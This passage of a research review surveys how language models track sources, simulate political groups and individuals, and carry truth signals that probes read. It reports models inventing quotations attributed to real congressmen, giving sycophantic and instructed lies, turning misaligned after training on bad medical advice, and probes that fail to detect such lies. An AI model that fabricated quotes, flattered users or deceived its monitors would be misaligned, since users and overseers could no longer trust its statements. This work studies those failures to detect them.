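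This pattern fits Castillo and colleagues' account, since a longer prompt gives the model more evidence about what kind of source it is continuing. Also supplying a suitable address raised the score from 47.8% to 48.3%. These differences are small, and other labels didn't help in the same way. Marking each document with an educational-quality score didn't speed up training, even though such a score seems a more direct guide to which text deserves weight.

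### Why a model can trust a source and not remember it

A model can answer a question such as "What did xyz do?" without knowing who introduced xyz as Cleopatra. If the source's reputation influences the model during training, by changing how each update affects later answers, the model does not need to store the source with the claim.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations as it answered questions about an alias, to test whether the probes could identify which tag had introduced the alias. With definitions in the usual order (tag, alias, person), the probes failed, even though the model used the reliable definitions more. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the researchers took the failure as a reason to doubt that the model looks up the tag when it answers.

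The probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag. Only that order requires the model to predict the tag from the alias, and language models often can't use an association in the opposite order to the one they learned, a failure known as the reversal curse. The model favoured the reliable tag in both orders, so trusting a source doesn't prevent a model from keeping a record of it. Web addresses at the start of documents have the same drawback as tags at the start of definitions, because the model learns to predict the text from the source and not the source from the text.

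The model may also store an unreliable source's claims without being able to use them. Pythia learned to predict definitions with either tag about equally well, so it could probably complete an unreliable definition if given the opening words, but it might still be unable to answer a question about what the source claimed. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' model could name a document when given its full text but not when given the model's own answer.

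Language models sometimes keep a record of when they learned something, and training can teach them to report it. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in sequence on six sets of facts that referred to their subjects by aliases. Linear probes could tell whether an alias came from the first or the last set with about 90% accuracy. After further training on questions about training stages, the model itself could report the stage with about 80% accuracy for aliases it hadn't practised on. In a separate test, they took the model as it was before the question training and gave it 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together. Probes still reached about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Such a record might help a model prefer newer information, but it doesn't show who made a claim, so it wouldn't distinguish two sources read at the same stage.

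The two citation experiments did not deliberately include contradictory documents, and the two reliability experiments did not train the model to cite. So it remains untested whether a model could learn to favour the more reliable of two sources and still report, when asked, what the other one claimed.

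## Can a model state the views of different people and groups without blending them?

A model predicts text better if it can tell what kind of author wrote it, as with the flat-earth pamphlet and the astronomy textbook. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposes that language models learn to model authors for this reason.

In Andreas's account, people with particular beliefs and goals write to communicate something, and the model sees only the text. Suppose it has to continue the sentence "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". The belief is false and rare, so general knowledge of vegetables won't help much, and the model has to predict what else a person who holds it would say. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs and goals, and that these representations affect what the models write.

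### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas illustrated both claims with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one unnamed author and listed ten statements that author believed. Andreas trained a small network (an LSTM, an older design than the transformer) on 10,000 of these articles.

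The network's own articles fell into the same three types in roughly equal numbers. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement and the two sets don't overlap, that is about as good as any method could do, because an author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16 and so look like a more consistent author. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first type of author, it wrote articles consistent with that type 89% of the time.

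Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a network trained on such text to have its own belief about a disputed statement, and that only the authors it models have beliefs. Real authors are much harder to tell apart than the ones in this text, though, and Andreas grants that real models infer authors' views less cleanly.

### Where a speaker stands politically

Political views provide a more realistic test because people's positions can be measured independently. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three older 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, who were members of one US Congress and the president. Each prompt ended "In 2019, [name] said that". They trained a linear probe on each attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political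 scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The best heads were mostly in the middle layers. Their predictions for politicians left out of the training data had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores.

The models might have memorised facts about famous politicians, so Kim and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining, on 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions correlated with ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The models could also have memorised these outlets' reputations, but the probes would not have transferred unless the models represented the slant of politicians and outlets in similar ways.

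The researchers also pushed the activations along the probes' directions while the models wrote about nine political issues. A stronger push towards one side generally produced text that leaned further that way, with correlations of 0.61 for Llama-2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. This steering worked best on immigration and abortion. Pushing the later layers had almost no effect, and very strong pushes made the text incoherent.

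A single left–right score leaves out much of what someone believes, since two politicians with the same score can disagree about many things. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, looked for more detailed differences by telling eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and recording the activations for about 9,500 common words. In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, how liberal a word was had almost no correlation with how good it was (0.02). With the liberal persona, more liberal words were also closer to "good" (0.75), and the same was true of more conservative words with the conservative persona (0.79).

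They then trained separate, much simpler word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two word models had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between a language model's two personas. So a model that has read both sides can partly reproduce the contrast between two models that have each read only one. It could not do so if training had merged the two outlooks. (The personas also changed the readings of truth probes, which complicates the search for a model's own beliefs.)

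### The right camp, with invented quotations

A model can represent a political camp well without tracking what its members have said. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe at layer 18 separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945. When asked directly, the model named the right party for only 64.4% of the tweets. AUC and accuracy are different measures, and many of the tweets had no political content, but the model seems to encode more about the tweet's author's party than its answers show.

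Tam then pushed the model's activations in a partisan direction while it completed 150 prompts on contested subjects. For the prompt "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for universal coverage, while a push to the right produced a warning about taxes, presented as a quotation from a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for the quotation. The model repeatedly attributed made-up quotations to real people who broadly belonged to the appropriate political camp.

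This is what we'd expect if the model adjusts its answers to the source but has no record of who said what. It can infer what a Republican congressman would probably say without having stored this congressman's actual statements. The steering may also have made fabrication more likely, so the result doesn't show how often the model invents quotations in normal use.

### Predicting what one person thinks

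If models can represent individuals as well as groups, they should predict a person's next opinion better when they know that person's earlier ones. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested this with votes by 5,775 users of the website Debate.org. They sorted each user's votes by date, used the oldest 80% as background and asked nine open models to predict the rest, 26,852 in all. They removed background statements that closely resembled the one being predicted.

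The table shows the models' average macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well they identify agreement and disagreement. Guessing would score about 50.

| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
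| Technology | 47.1 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |

For predicting a person's views on religion and politics, their earlier stances (16 on average) were slightly less useful than their age, income, stated ideology and similar details. Earlier stances helped more on subjects such as sports, where demographics are weak predictors of opinion.

Even the best model, Phi-4, reached only 63.5 with both kinds of information. The models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and Malone and colleagues had no human predictions for comparison, so the task may be hard for people too. People's votes in online debates aren't always consistent, and knowing someone's view on God does little to help predict their view on chess.

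In a larger study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by putting each person's answers to over 500 questions in the prompt. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared each twin's answers with the person's own. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the answer scale.

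| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with the first two rows. A model that knew nothing about the person was almost as accurate as the full twin, and hundreds of personal answers brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy over demographics. The answers did improve the correlation, so the twins captured something individual, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² = 0.039).

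### A correct average with the wrong members

Suppose 60% of a group agree with a proposal and 40% disagree. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the group's average is 0.6. A model could reproduce this average by having every simulated member answer 0.6, a slight lean towards agreement, or by drawing each member's answer at random with a 60% chance of agreement.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Two members give the same answer | Simulated answer matches the real person's |
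|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 0.6 | 0.49 | 52% | – |
| Everyone lukewarm | 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Random draws | 0.6 | 0.49 | 52% | 52% |

The lukewarm simulation gets the average exactly right although nobody in the group holds the view it gives to everyone. It is a pooled belief for the group. The random simulation also gets the amount of disagreement right, but it does no better than chance at working out who disagrees. (The 52% is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4.)

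When language models simulate a group of people, their answers often vary less than the real people's answers. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that in an experiment on affordable housing, a Phi model had relatively low error on the average answers across 27 cells, but its answers within each cell were almost identical. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that the answers of digital twins, which are simulations of individual people, varied less than the people's own answers on 154 of 164 outcomes.

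In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. In one example, Qwen3-32B gave the same neutral answer to a moral question for two very different personas. Its answers for the most liberal and the most conservative personas also clustered around that answer. Across the moral questions, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. Adding more personas made little difference.

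The same models could also exaggerate differences. In a personality test, the models that followed their assigned traits most closely separated simulated people with high and low levels of a trait by more than six standard deviations. Psychologists consider a difference of two huge. The comparison is rough because no real participant was told to be highly extroverted, but the result suggests that a model told to treat an attribute as important may caricature the person.

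Simulated people can also be too consistent. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of US adults, on 52 attitudes. The personas' attitudes were much more tightly linked than people's, so knowing one opinion made the others easier to predict.

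### Text about a group and text by its members

Some errors probably occur because the model doesn't track who is speaking. Training text seldom states the author's identity, and a phrase such as "a blind person" may well have been written by someone who isn't blind. A model asked to speak as a blind person could therefore give an answer it learned from sighted people's ideas about blindness.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this by comparing free-text answers from four models, including GPT-4, with answers from 3,200 human participants, across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imagined how a member of another group would answer.

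On a question about life in the US, six measures of similarity for each of four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The effect largely disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

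Giving the model a name typical of Black Americans, instead of the words "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers closer to those of Black men and women themselves. This supports the explanation, because names often appear with text that their owners wrote. Using names didn't work as well for White men and women.

The models also gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, didn't solve the problem because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

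Wang and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to a training objective that rewards the most likely text. That can't be the full explanation, since a model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce a group's disagreements, just as it would keep both of the bridge's dates. Later training on human ratings can also reduce variety, but one of the four models had been fine-tuned on data without moralising answers, and its answers were still less varied than people's.

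### Restoring the variation

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the lost variation with a collision ratio:

collision ratio = P(two simulated answers match) / P(two people's answers match).

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. In the example above, the lukewarm simulation would score 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. The researchers tested four recent small models on three large surveys, telling each model which demographic group to answer for. Three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to 1.

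They also proved that the difference between the two probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. So a model that predicts people's answers well enough has to reproduce the variety in those answers.

The experiments were consistent with this. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 or more individual answers, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move the ratio further from 1. The model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before coming back down.

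The type of training data seems to matter, since learning to play characters is different from learning how often real people give each answer. Xiao and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on literary characters gave the middle answer to 84% of personality questions, and its answers covered much less of the human range than the original model's did.

A collision ratio of 1 also doesn't show that the answers are right. If the correct split is 60% agreeing and 40% disagreeing, a simulated group with those percentages reversed has the same ratio as one with the correct split. Even if the split is correct, the model may have drawn answers at random, regardless of who each person is.

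Asking the model to describe the group, instead of playing its members one at a time, can also recover some variation without further training. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models are better at describing a group's range of answers than at simulating it. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* builds on this by having the model estimate the distribution before assigning answers to individuals. It uses Verbalized Sampling, in which the model lists several possible answers with a probability for each.

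So a model may be able to state that 40% of a group disagree, even if every member it plays agrees. If so, the uniform answers come from the model failing to use information it has about the group, and they don't show that training merged the members' views. Assigning the right answer to each person is harder. The digital twins did this poorly even with hundreds of that person's answers in the prompt.

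## Do internal truth signals follow the model's own view or the speaker's?

A model can write as Charles Darwin and assert things that Darwin believed but scientists have since rejected. Its words don't show whether it treats those claims as true while it writes them. Researchers therefore look for a truth direction in the model's activations and check whether the signal changes when the model writes as someone else.

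### How researchers find a truth direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a standard recipe. They took about 1,600 simple statements, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false. They recorded the residual stream at each full stop, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence, and fitted a linear probe:

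P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h)).

Here h is the recorded vector minus the average vector over the training statements. The weights w are the truth direction, and w · h is the statement's truth score. An AUC of 1 means the probe scores every true statement above every false one, 0.5 is what guessing would get, and 0 means it scores every false statement above every true one.

In a list like this, a true statement such as "Paris is in France" is also what most authors write, what fits the rest of a sensible text and what a helpful assistant would say. A probe could score perfectly by detecting any of these properties instead of truth. They differ from truth only when a text contains errors or a speaker is wrong.

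### Why models might have one

Training texts aren't labeled true or false, so a model must have some other reason to represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that the reason is that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, an author who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

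They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect support, because the label generally marks events that the article itself says did not happen. An article that reports a cancelled meeting, for example, isn't making a false claim.

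Their main evidence is a toy model, a transformer with a single layer. It reads sequences that pair a subject with an attribute, then a second subject with a second attribute, such as "Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading saves the model an average of

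−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even at 99%, a truth direction appeared, but late in training. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and at first predicted them even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, true and false sequences separated along a direction, and the model became less sure of the memorised attribute when the first statement was false.

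Attention adds a contribution from the subject to one from the attribute. If the attribute is the one the model has memorised for that subject, the two partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The next step rescales all vectors to the same length, which strengthens the model's prediction after a true statement and weakens it after a false one.

Earlier errors also affect Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. In a test about which languages people speak, it assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing its activations towards the "true" side tended to raise that probability. This fits the hypothesis, although the researchers don't claim that large models compute truth the way their toy model does.

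In the toy model, "true" means only the attribute that appears most often with a subject. The model detects a false statement by comparing it with what it has memorised, and uses the result to predict what comes next in the same text. If truth directions in real language models arise this way, they depend on both the model's knowledge and the reliability of the current source.

### How far the directions transfer

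A probe trained to detect truth in one kind of statement often fails on another. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for simple statements about cities, then tested it on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probe was almost perfect on simple statements but almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. It worked on both kinds from the middle layers on. The early layers seem to encode something closer to whether the city and country belong together than to whether the statement is true.

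Probes transferred less well to harder statements. Those trained on single facts failed on statements about how many of five cities are in Germany, and those trained on one-step sums failed on sums with three operations. Even putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without it.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but they barely beat chance on two kinds of lie (AUC about 0.55).

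In one test, of sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after an invented user with a PhD had suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the user's expertise may have changed the model's own view, in which case a truth probe should not flag the new answer as a lie.

In the other test, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, the researchers labelled the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked only literal truth would rank these statements backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked whether statements fit the role would score near 1. The observed score of about 0.55 matches neither.

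A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement worked on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe usually finds a mixture. But the general direction may do little to help the model answer correctly. Adjusting the activations of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along most of the specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the same adjustment along the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

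Fine-tuning Llama models into chat assistants also made their sycophantic answers harder to detect with probes trained on ordinary truths. The probes' AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Instructed lying is hard to interpret for a related reason. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to assess statements incorrectly, and its accuracy on simple ones fell from 97% to 10%. Probes on the middle layers could still predict whether it would answer "True" or "False". They suggest that the model still represents the fact and changes only its choice of word, in later layers. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and when the model lies consistently, its answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe can therefore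 predict the answer from a representation of either the truth or the answer itself.

### A conversation that reverses the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a truth direction across whole conversations. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No". They recorded the activations at the answer word, so they could score both answers regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

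The experiments began with a control prompt in which a user tells the model that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two reversed answers as examples. A direction fitted without this prompt reversed when the prompt was used, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. The direction might therefore have been tracking the answer that the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

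To remove this confound, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling answers by the real facts in both cases. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would fail on half of this training data. They used the new direction in their main experiments.

They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer).

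Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means the direction now ranks the false answers as more factual.

In one conversation, published earlier, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed both to Gemma as though Gemma had written the chatbot's lines. The table shows how accurately Gemma answered questions before and after the replays.

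| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The truth signal changed in the same way. The margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. They counted denying consciousness as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute, but the chakra conversation doesn't have this problem.

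The opposite-day control rules out only a direction that follows the model's answers every time they reverse, because the new direction had to stay the same when opposite day reversed them. In both conversations, the signal stayed in place where the model's answers stayed correct and reversed where they became mostly wrong. The direction could therefore still be following the answer the model would give in any conversation that doesn't resemble opposite day.

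### The signal switches with the speaker

The most useful experiment for source attribution is a scripted argument in which Gemma plays two language models, one insisting that they are conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the truth signal began to switch back and forth with the speaker. It seems to have depended on who was speaking. It wasn't settling on one blend of everything said so far, because both speakers' claims remained in the context throughout.

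Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows or believes. Another result supports this interpretation. At the end of the chakra conversation, they added an exchange in which the user says it was an evaluation and the model criticises its own answers. The margin then moved a long way back towards the facts, although it didn't become positive again. A model that had lost the facts could hardly have recovered them from this exchange.

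Stories changed the signal much less than the conversations did. The signal on related questions hardly changed when the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious. So false text in the context isn't enough to reverse the signal, and it matters whether the model appears to have asserted the claims itself or only told a story.

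The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to the role in a conversation, or the smallest one may have followed the conversation poorly. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal too, but it was too inaccurate on the other questions for the researchers to test it further.

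The researchers also tried to steer the model with a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer. With no prior conversation, pushing along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. This reversal didn't happen in the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation can have the opposite effect in another. The experiment doesn't show that the original truth signal affects answers, since the researchers read that signal only after an answer was in place.

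### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reached almost the opposite conclusion about prompted roles. The study used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five invented characters typical of their time. Each had one set of 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and another 120 on similar topics that the person would have known were false.

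All these statements are false today, so a signal that tracked only truth should stay low for both sets. If it tracked what the character accepts, it should rise for the accepted claims.

The researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt describing the character made the model claim that identity 100% of the time. In a middle layer, the prompt lowered the probe's raw scores for every kind of statement. Scores fell by 0.91 for claims the character would accept, 1.88 for claims the character would reject, and 1.61 for statements that were true then and now. The character's views therefore had some effect, but the falsehoods the character would accept didn't move into the range of true statements.

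### Four ways to change what a model says

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the researchers also tried three kinds of training. In plain fine-tuning, the model learned from 300 answers written in character. Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It taught the model to prefer answers in character to its usual answers, and then to describe itself as that person.

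The third kind of training, on bad medical advice, produced emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Afterwards, 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

The study measured belief in three ways, two of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. The first was a probe score, rescaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. In the challenge test, the model appeared to have made a claim, and the user replied that many experts disagree. In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

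| Training | Rise in truth score | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover claims a historical figure would accept. For emergent misalignment, the truth score covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the behavioural tests cover a broader set of falsehoods. The order of the truth scores is therefore more informative than the exact differences.

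The fine-tuned model mostly acted as if it knew the character's mistaken beliefs were false. It defended only 14% of them, compared with 65% of statements that were true both then and now. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Prompted models defended the mistaken beliefs even less often. Still, the probe's truth scores were somewhat related to behaviour. The fine-tuned models defended about 27% of their statements that scored one standard deviation above average, against 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below.

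Character training had a deeper effect. The model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The measured change in its truth signal depends heavily on the method, because training rotated the truth direction. In a later layer, the accepted falsehoods rose relative to the rejected ones by 0.20 on a probe retrained on the new model, by 0.04 on the original probe, and by 0.39 on the original probe after the researchers recalibrated its scale for the new model. All three measurements show a rise, so the shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

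### What emergent misalignment changed

The emergent-misalignment result doesn't have this problem. The rise for statements denying atrocities was 0.48 with the original probe and scale, larger than the 0.29 with a retrained probe.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play either. The researchers trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, with the same settings and number of examples as for the misaligned model. The character model defended 3% of Lovelace's mistaken beliefs, and their truth score rose by 0.17. The misaligned model defended 46% of its false claims, and their truth score rose by 0.44.

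The behavioural tests probably overstate how specific the new beliefs were. The misaligned models defended false claims of every kind, including ordinary factual errors unrelated to their training, so they seem to have become reluctant to take back anything they had said. The probe was more selective. In Llama, truth scores rose by 0.29 for denials of atrocities and by 0.01 for ordinary false facts.

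The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes part of its worldview. The results fit this explanation but don't show why training on bad medical advice should change how a model represents history. Training a different model on insecure code also raised its truth scores for atrocity denial by 0.23, although only 1.3% of its answers were misaligned.

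### Why one study found reversals and the other didn't

Both studies found that the signal for general knowledge stayed mostly stable. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, the signal for basic science hardly changed during conversations about consciousness and chakras. In the other study, most of the difference between true and false statements remained when the model played historical characters. The studies disagree about claims that belong to the role.

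The probes read different tokens. Lampinen and colleagues read the answer word in the assistant's turn, where the model has already committed to "Yes" or "No". The role-play study read the end of a statement in the user's turn, which the model may process as someone else's claim. This difference probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the role-play study also scored statements in the assistant's turn and found no significant change.

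Another difference is that the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" may change with the model's role, because the question is about whoever "you" refers to. If the model is playing a conscious machine, "yes" is accurate about that character. A claim about the aether has the same truth value whoever is speaking.

How the researchers set up the role may matter most. The historical prompts described a character, such as Darwin, and what he could know, which gave the model a name and a style of writing to adopt. The conversations included several turns in which the model had already asserted the disputed claims, as when the chatbot in the chakra conversation took a position and defended it. This difference would also explain why the stories had so little effect.

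The comparison is between only a few conversations and 15 characters, tested in different models. Nobody has yet combined the two by having a model play Darwin and argue for the aether over several turns, and applying the probe to its yes-or-no answers about the aether.

### A fixed probe after the user pushes back

In ordinary conversations, a user may question an answer without assigning the model a role. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct. He then applied the same probe, without retraining it, to the model's next answer, after the user replied.

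Qwen2.5-7B rarely corrected itself unless the user gave an answer. Across 200 questions, it corrected none of its wrong answers when asked again, 12 when the user made an unsupported objection, and 65 when the user objected and stated the right answer.

When the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise was 0.32 on questions the probe hadn't been trained on. The estimate also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, and fell when a user talked the model out of a correct one. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth.

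Part of this may happen because the probe works less well after the first turn. A wrong answer starts with a low score, so a weaker probe would let the score drift up towards the middle. Tran's control can't rule this out because it used probes trained on shuffled labels, which have no real signal to lose.

The pattern also doesn't hold across all models. On new questions, results from Llama-3-8B supported it, but Qwen2-7B showed little change, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen2.5-14B gave mixed results. The finding is still a useful warning for anyone who fits a probe to first answers and uses it to monitor a long conversation.

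### What the signal might be tracking

In these results, the truth signal mostly reflects what the model learned in training when the claim is a settled fact, but it can follow the speaker when the model appears to have made the claim in the current conversation.

The simplest alternative explanation is that a truth probe only measures how likely a statement is, since true statements are common in training text. The role-play study's results count against this. Its probe gave nearly the same score to claims about the aether (−1.10) and to invented errors that people at the time would already have rejected (−0.97), although the aether claims must be far more common. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.41. Likelihood remains a reasonable explanation for the early layers, where negation reversed Poulis and colleagues' probe.

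A probe might also measure coherence, or how well a statement fits the text before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that supporting or contradicting premises changed where a sentence fell along a truth direction. Moving the premises along that direction also moved the sentences that depended on them. This is good causal evidence that the model evaluates claims together. But irrelevant text also had a sizeable effect, which sensible reasoning from premises wouldn't produce.

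Coherence with the whole context can't easily explain the scripted argument, because the signal kept switching with each turn even after both sides had spoken. Coherence with what the current speaker has said explains it better. That explanation is hard to distinguish in practice from endorsement by the current persona, unless the persona has views it hasn't yet stated. The historical prompts come close to such a case, and the signal moved only a little there.

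*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) provides indirect support for the persona reading. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama 3.2-3B answer as honest characters, such as a fact-checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, and found the main directions along which the characters differed. Probes that used only three of these directions often detected deception on new datasets better than probes that used all the activations. The same approach worked for sycophancy. However, the smaller probes may have done better partly because three inputs leave fewer accidental patterns to learn. The study also measured deceptive and sycophantic behaviour, not whether the model represented a statement as true.

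The role-play study gives some evidence that models represent truth and endorsement separately. A second probe was 95% accurate at distinguishing claims that a historical figure would accept from claims they would reject, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. So the activations contain information about which falsehoods belong to an earlier worldview, separately from the information that they are false. However, the second probe may only have learned to recognise old scientific theories, without linking them to Darwin or anyone else.

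## What does this mean for training models to be truthful?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on accurate answers to common misconceptions, and the model then answers other questions more accurately too. Training may have changed which claims the model holds. Or the model may have kept all the claims it had learned, true and false, while training selected a truthful persona from the kinds of author it could already imitate.

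The accounts differ most on questions unlike the training questions. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about the climate. If training only changes claims, the model's answers about the climate should stay the same. If it selects a persona, they should improve, provided the pretraining data includes truthful authors writing about the climate. But the old falsehoods would still be in the weights, and a prompt that called for a different author could make the model repeat them.

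### The persona hypothesis

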